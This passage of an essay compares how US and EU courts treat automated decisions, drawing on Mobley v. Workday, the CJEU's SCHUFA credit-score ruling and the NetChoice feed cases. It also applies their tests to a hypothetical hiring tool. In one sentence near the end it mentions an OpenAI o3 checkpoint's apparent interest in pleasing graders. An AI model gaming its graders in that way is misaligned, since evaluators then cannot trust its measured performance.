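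The federal laws against such discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on this argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). She agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Following earlier appeals court decisions, she held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing.

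An agent in discrimination law does part of an employer's job, by whatever means, whereas the agent in Kenton and colleagues' test changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different consequences. Lin cited an older case about a company that ran a pension plan and paid men more than women, based on mortality tables. The appeals court considered only which responsibility the employer had handed over, not whether clerks or machines did the sums. By Workday's reasoning, Lin wrote, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

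But not every vendor is an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then removes everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated, but the company that made the spreadsheet has taken no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose program delivers the rejections. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others. In Lin's view, such software takes part in the decision rather than just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way." She ruled that a vendor can be an agent, but she did not decide whether Workday's tools did what Mobley says, because at this stage she had to assume that his factual claims were true.

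A trained model with fixed parameters applies its formula to each application as mechanically as a spreadsheet does, so the contrast between "rote" and "taking part" doesn't separate filters from choosers. The two tools differ in who settled the criteria. The spreadsheet's user picks the age of forty, whereas an employer that buys a trained model may not know what the model responds to.

A model trained on one employer's past hires would be a harder case, because the employer supplied the examples but never stated a rule. Mobley made a similar claim in his complaint, that the software caters to each client's prejudices. Workday responded that if the tools vary between employers, there is no single practice to challenge. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, since the rejections came from employers in many industries. She therefore didn't have to decide whether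 software that copies one employer's habits is merely carrying out that employer's instructions.

### Discrimination without intent

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. A *disparate treatment* claim alleges that someone intended to discriminate. A *disparate impact* claim alleges that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. To prove disparate impact, Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and show that it causes the disparity.

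Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds her court, knowing about a bad effect isn't the same as intending it. Bratman drew much the same distinction with his two bomber pilots. The relevant intention is the company's, and nobody in the case has suggested looking for one in the software.

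A disparate impact claim works against a plain filter because it requires only a practice and an effect. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters people out by proxies such as gaps in their employment history, which could count against people who have been ill. In Sober's terms, such a tool would select *for* an unbroken work history, and the result would be selection *of* healthy people. Workday told ITPro that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That may be true, but it answers only the charge of selecting for a protected trait. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race either, yet it underestimated Black patients' needs.

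### The case in 2025 and 2026

The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let other applicants aged forty or over join the age claim. Workday had objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, and that its system can't reject applicants without some involvement from the employer. Lin replied that taking part in a decision is "broader than auto-rejections". One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter can still interview an applicant labelled "low", but might have been more likely to do so without the label.

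The lawsuit has moved slowly since then:

- **March 2026.** Workday had argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position that HR Dive traces to two other appeals courts. Lin disagreed. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing plays down the order and says that it changed little.
- **June 2026.** Lin allowed claims under California law, even from people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools in California.
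- **July 2026.** Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page records that Lin refused to let Workday take the question about the age law straight to the appeals court.
- **November 2026.** Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to reject wider classes that could include millions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The June ruling raised the question of where a program's decision takes place. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a lawyer says the plaintiffs argue that the scoring and rejection decisions come from Workday's operations in California. Workday's spokesperson told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else".

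The company repeated this defence in its November filings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that each of its more than 11,500 customer organisations chooses whether to switch the tools on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also said there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined the case.

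One of its arguments resembles an experiment. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed tools and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The argument is that if the tools made no difference, they can't have caused the disparity. But many applicants are rejected or hear nothing whatever software the employer uses, and these statements come from people who chose to complain. Comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the tools would be much more informative.

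### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and told it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said the lenders make the decisions.

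Her complaint depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could already be such a decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges went through three conditions:

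1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its introductory text says that a decision "may include a measure" that evaluates someone. The judges concluded that the word is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's calculation met this condition, and nobody disputed it.
3. *It must affect the person significantly.* The German court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

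When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Whether the calculation counts as a decision therefore depends partly on what the lender does. If lenders consulted SCHUFA's score but usually made up their own minds, the same formula run on the same data would probably not count as a decision.

The judges also had a practical reason to treat the score itself as a decision. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the score had counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, OQ couldn't have claimed that information from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have provided it, because lenders generally don't know how the score works. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls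 on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly agreed. In both cases, she has at least the right to give her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The article also allows automated decisions authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards.

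In February 2025 the CJEU applied the right to information in an Austrian case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, although her score was good. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A formula alone wouldn't be enough, because few customers could tell from it why they had failed the check.

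### Feeds that only follow the user

Workday and SCHUFA wanted to distance themselves from their software's output. Social media companies have instead argued that their feeds are their own expression, which would give them a defence against regulation because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects expression from government interference.

Texas barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoints they expressed, and Florida passed a related law. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a US Supreme Court majority compared the platforms with newspaper editors. It said that when Facebook or YouTube uses its published standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. But the justices sent both cases back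 to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered.

In a footnote, the majority said its ruling did not deal with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without applying any independent standard for content. Such a feed sorts posts, but the majority left open whether the sorting expresses a message from the company.

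Justice Amy Coney Barrett took up the point in a separate opinion, which doesn't bind other courts, and considered three algorithms. If people at a company decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate, and write a program to find and delete them, the program carries out their choice, even if it does most of the deleting unsupervised. If a program just shows each user whatever it calculates the user will like, the answer "might be different". Finally, she asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to work out what is hateful.

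Barrett's distinction resembles the one between rote software and software that takes part in a decision, but the legal consequence differs. The more a tool works out for itself, the stronger the case that a hiring tool's vendor has taken on an employer's duties, and the weaker a moderation tool's owner's claim to free speech. Her question also comes closest to asking about a state of mind, that of the people who deployed the tool. Even a model with clear preferences of its own wouldn't help the company, because she was looking for a choice by "a human being with First Amendment rights".

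Commentators disagree about how many feeds the footnote covers. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* argues that the vast majority of decisions about where to place posts on the main platforms follow users' behaviour, so the footnote excludes most of what a feed does. A critic on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy complains that Barrett describes an algorithm that no one is proposing. Both could be right, since most individual placements may depend on what the user clicked on before, while hardly any whole feed runs without content rules. The Supreme Court has not addressed the question, raised in the newsletter, of what happens when one algorithm both follows users' behaviour and applies content rules.

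The Ninth Circuit considered the question in September 2025, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. A California law requires parents' consent before platforms can show children what it calls addictive feeds, which The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025) describes as algorithms that pick media for users according to their online behaviour. The judges largely upheld the law. They accepted that some personalised feeds may be expressive, but said this depends on the facts about each feed, and that NetChoice hadn't shown that most uses of the law would be unconstitutional. EPIC, a campaign group that had supported the law in court, stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* how little evidence NetChoice had offered about particular platforms.

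MediaPost's *Court Upholds California Restrictions On Social Media Recommendations* quotes Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote that an algorithm promoting the platform's own message is likely to be protected, while one that picks posts based on users' online activity "probably is not expressive" and might instead reflect "users' revealed preferences". That term, which is Samuelson's, makes clear that the preferences belong to the users. But the company has preferences too. People there may have deliberately chosen to rank posts in a way that holds users' attention and sells advertising. On Nelson's view, that choice still might not be expression, because a company can want people to keep watching without taking a view on which posts are worthwhile.

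NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider the panel's decision. The trade group objected that the panel had narrowed *Moody* and given courts no workable test. The second objection has some merit, because a spectrum from the platform's message to the user's preferences shows judges what to look for but not where protection stops.

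### One hiring tool under three tests

Suppose a warehouse company has 100 applicants for a job and uses another firm's software to reject 90 of them. It could do this in three ways:

- **A rule.** The company tells the software to reject anyone without a forklift licence, and 90 applicants have none.
- **A score.** The vendor's model, trained on data from many employers, scores the applicants, and the software rejects the lowest 90.
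- **Advice.** A recruiter sees the same scores, and she rejects 90 people herself.

Hiring for a warehouse isn't normally expression, so Barrett's question applies only by analogy. Here the question is whether the software carries out a choice a person made.

| Version | Is the vendor an employer's agent, as in Mobley? | Is there an automated decision, as in SCHUFA? | Does it carry out a human choice, as Barrett asked? |
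|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Probably not | Yes, by the company | Yes |
| Score | Plausibly | Yes, by the company, and perhaps by the vendor too | Doubtful |
| Advice | Plausibly | Only if she relies heavily on the score | Yes, if she judges for herself |

The American and European tests give very different results for the forklift rule. In American law, the vendor is like the maker of the spreadsheet, and any claim would be against the warehouse company. In European law, rejecting 90 people without human involvement is an automated decision, however simple the rule. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example. The company would therefore have to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, even though it chose the rule itself and could justify it in a sentence.

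The tests also differ when the tool only advises a recruiter. The CJEU would probably treat the scoring as a decision if she follows the scores for 99 applicants in 100, but probably not if she reads every file and often overrules them. The court set no percentage, and many cases will fall between these two. Lin's 2025 order, by contrast, let the claims go forward together whatever weight each employer gave to the recommendations, because the alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms. The weight could still matter a good deal at trial, since a label that no recruiter reads can't have kept anyone from getting an interview.

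The vendor's status under *SCHUFA* is also uncertain because SCHUFA ran its own scoring business and passed the results to lenders. A vendor that only processes applications on an employer's instructions may have a different legal position, and the ruling didn't cover that arrangement.

By the definitions used here, the rule and the score are both filters, yet the answers for them differ in two of the three columns. If the vendor replaced its model with a chooser that changed its list as soon as the company described a different job, none of the answers about the score would need to change. If the company used OpenAI's late o3 checkpoint, with its apparent interest in pleasing graders, only to write the rejection letters, OpenAI would be in the same position as the email provider. The legal tests depend on what work people have handed over and what follows from it, so their results aren't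 evidence about what a system is like inside.

### Whether calling software a decider lets people off

Someone might object that courts repeat the mistake of Darwin's early critics when they use words such as "decision" for the output of a formula. On this view, the mistake does more harm in a courtroom than in biology because it helps the people responsible avoid blame. When a patient on a waiting list asks for an explanation, an organisation would like to be able to say "the algorithm decided".

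But the rulings use these words to put duties on companies. In *Mobley*, the defendant and alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Lin, who shared the objector's worry, wrote that accepting Workday's argument would let companies avoid liability by saying they had handed hiring to someone else or to artificial intelligence. Making the vendor liable doesn't release the employer, because employers can't shed their responsibility by delegating it. In the German case, SCHUFA stood to avoid a duty by arguing that its score was not a decision.

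At the hearing, Lin posed a hypothetical to Workday that shows what happens without such a rule. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it have no idea. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be, even though the vendor plainly intended the result.

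A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Under such a law, the employer has to answer for the outcome whether or not the software decided anything.

The objection is stronger outside the courtroom. A rejected applicant who reads that "the system" turned her down may never learn there is a company to complain to, and a legal duty has little effect if nobody can show that a company has broken it. Workday said in its November filings that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' own expert therefore did no analysis by age. More than 15,000 people have joined a claim that the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage, but the lawyers can't yet tell from their records how often the tools gave older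 people a lower score.
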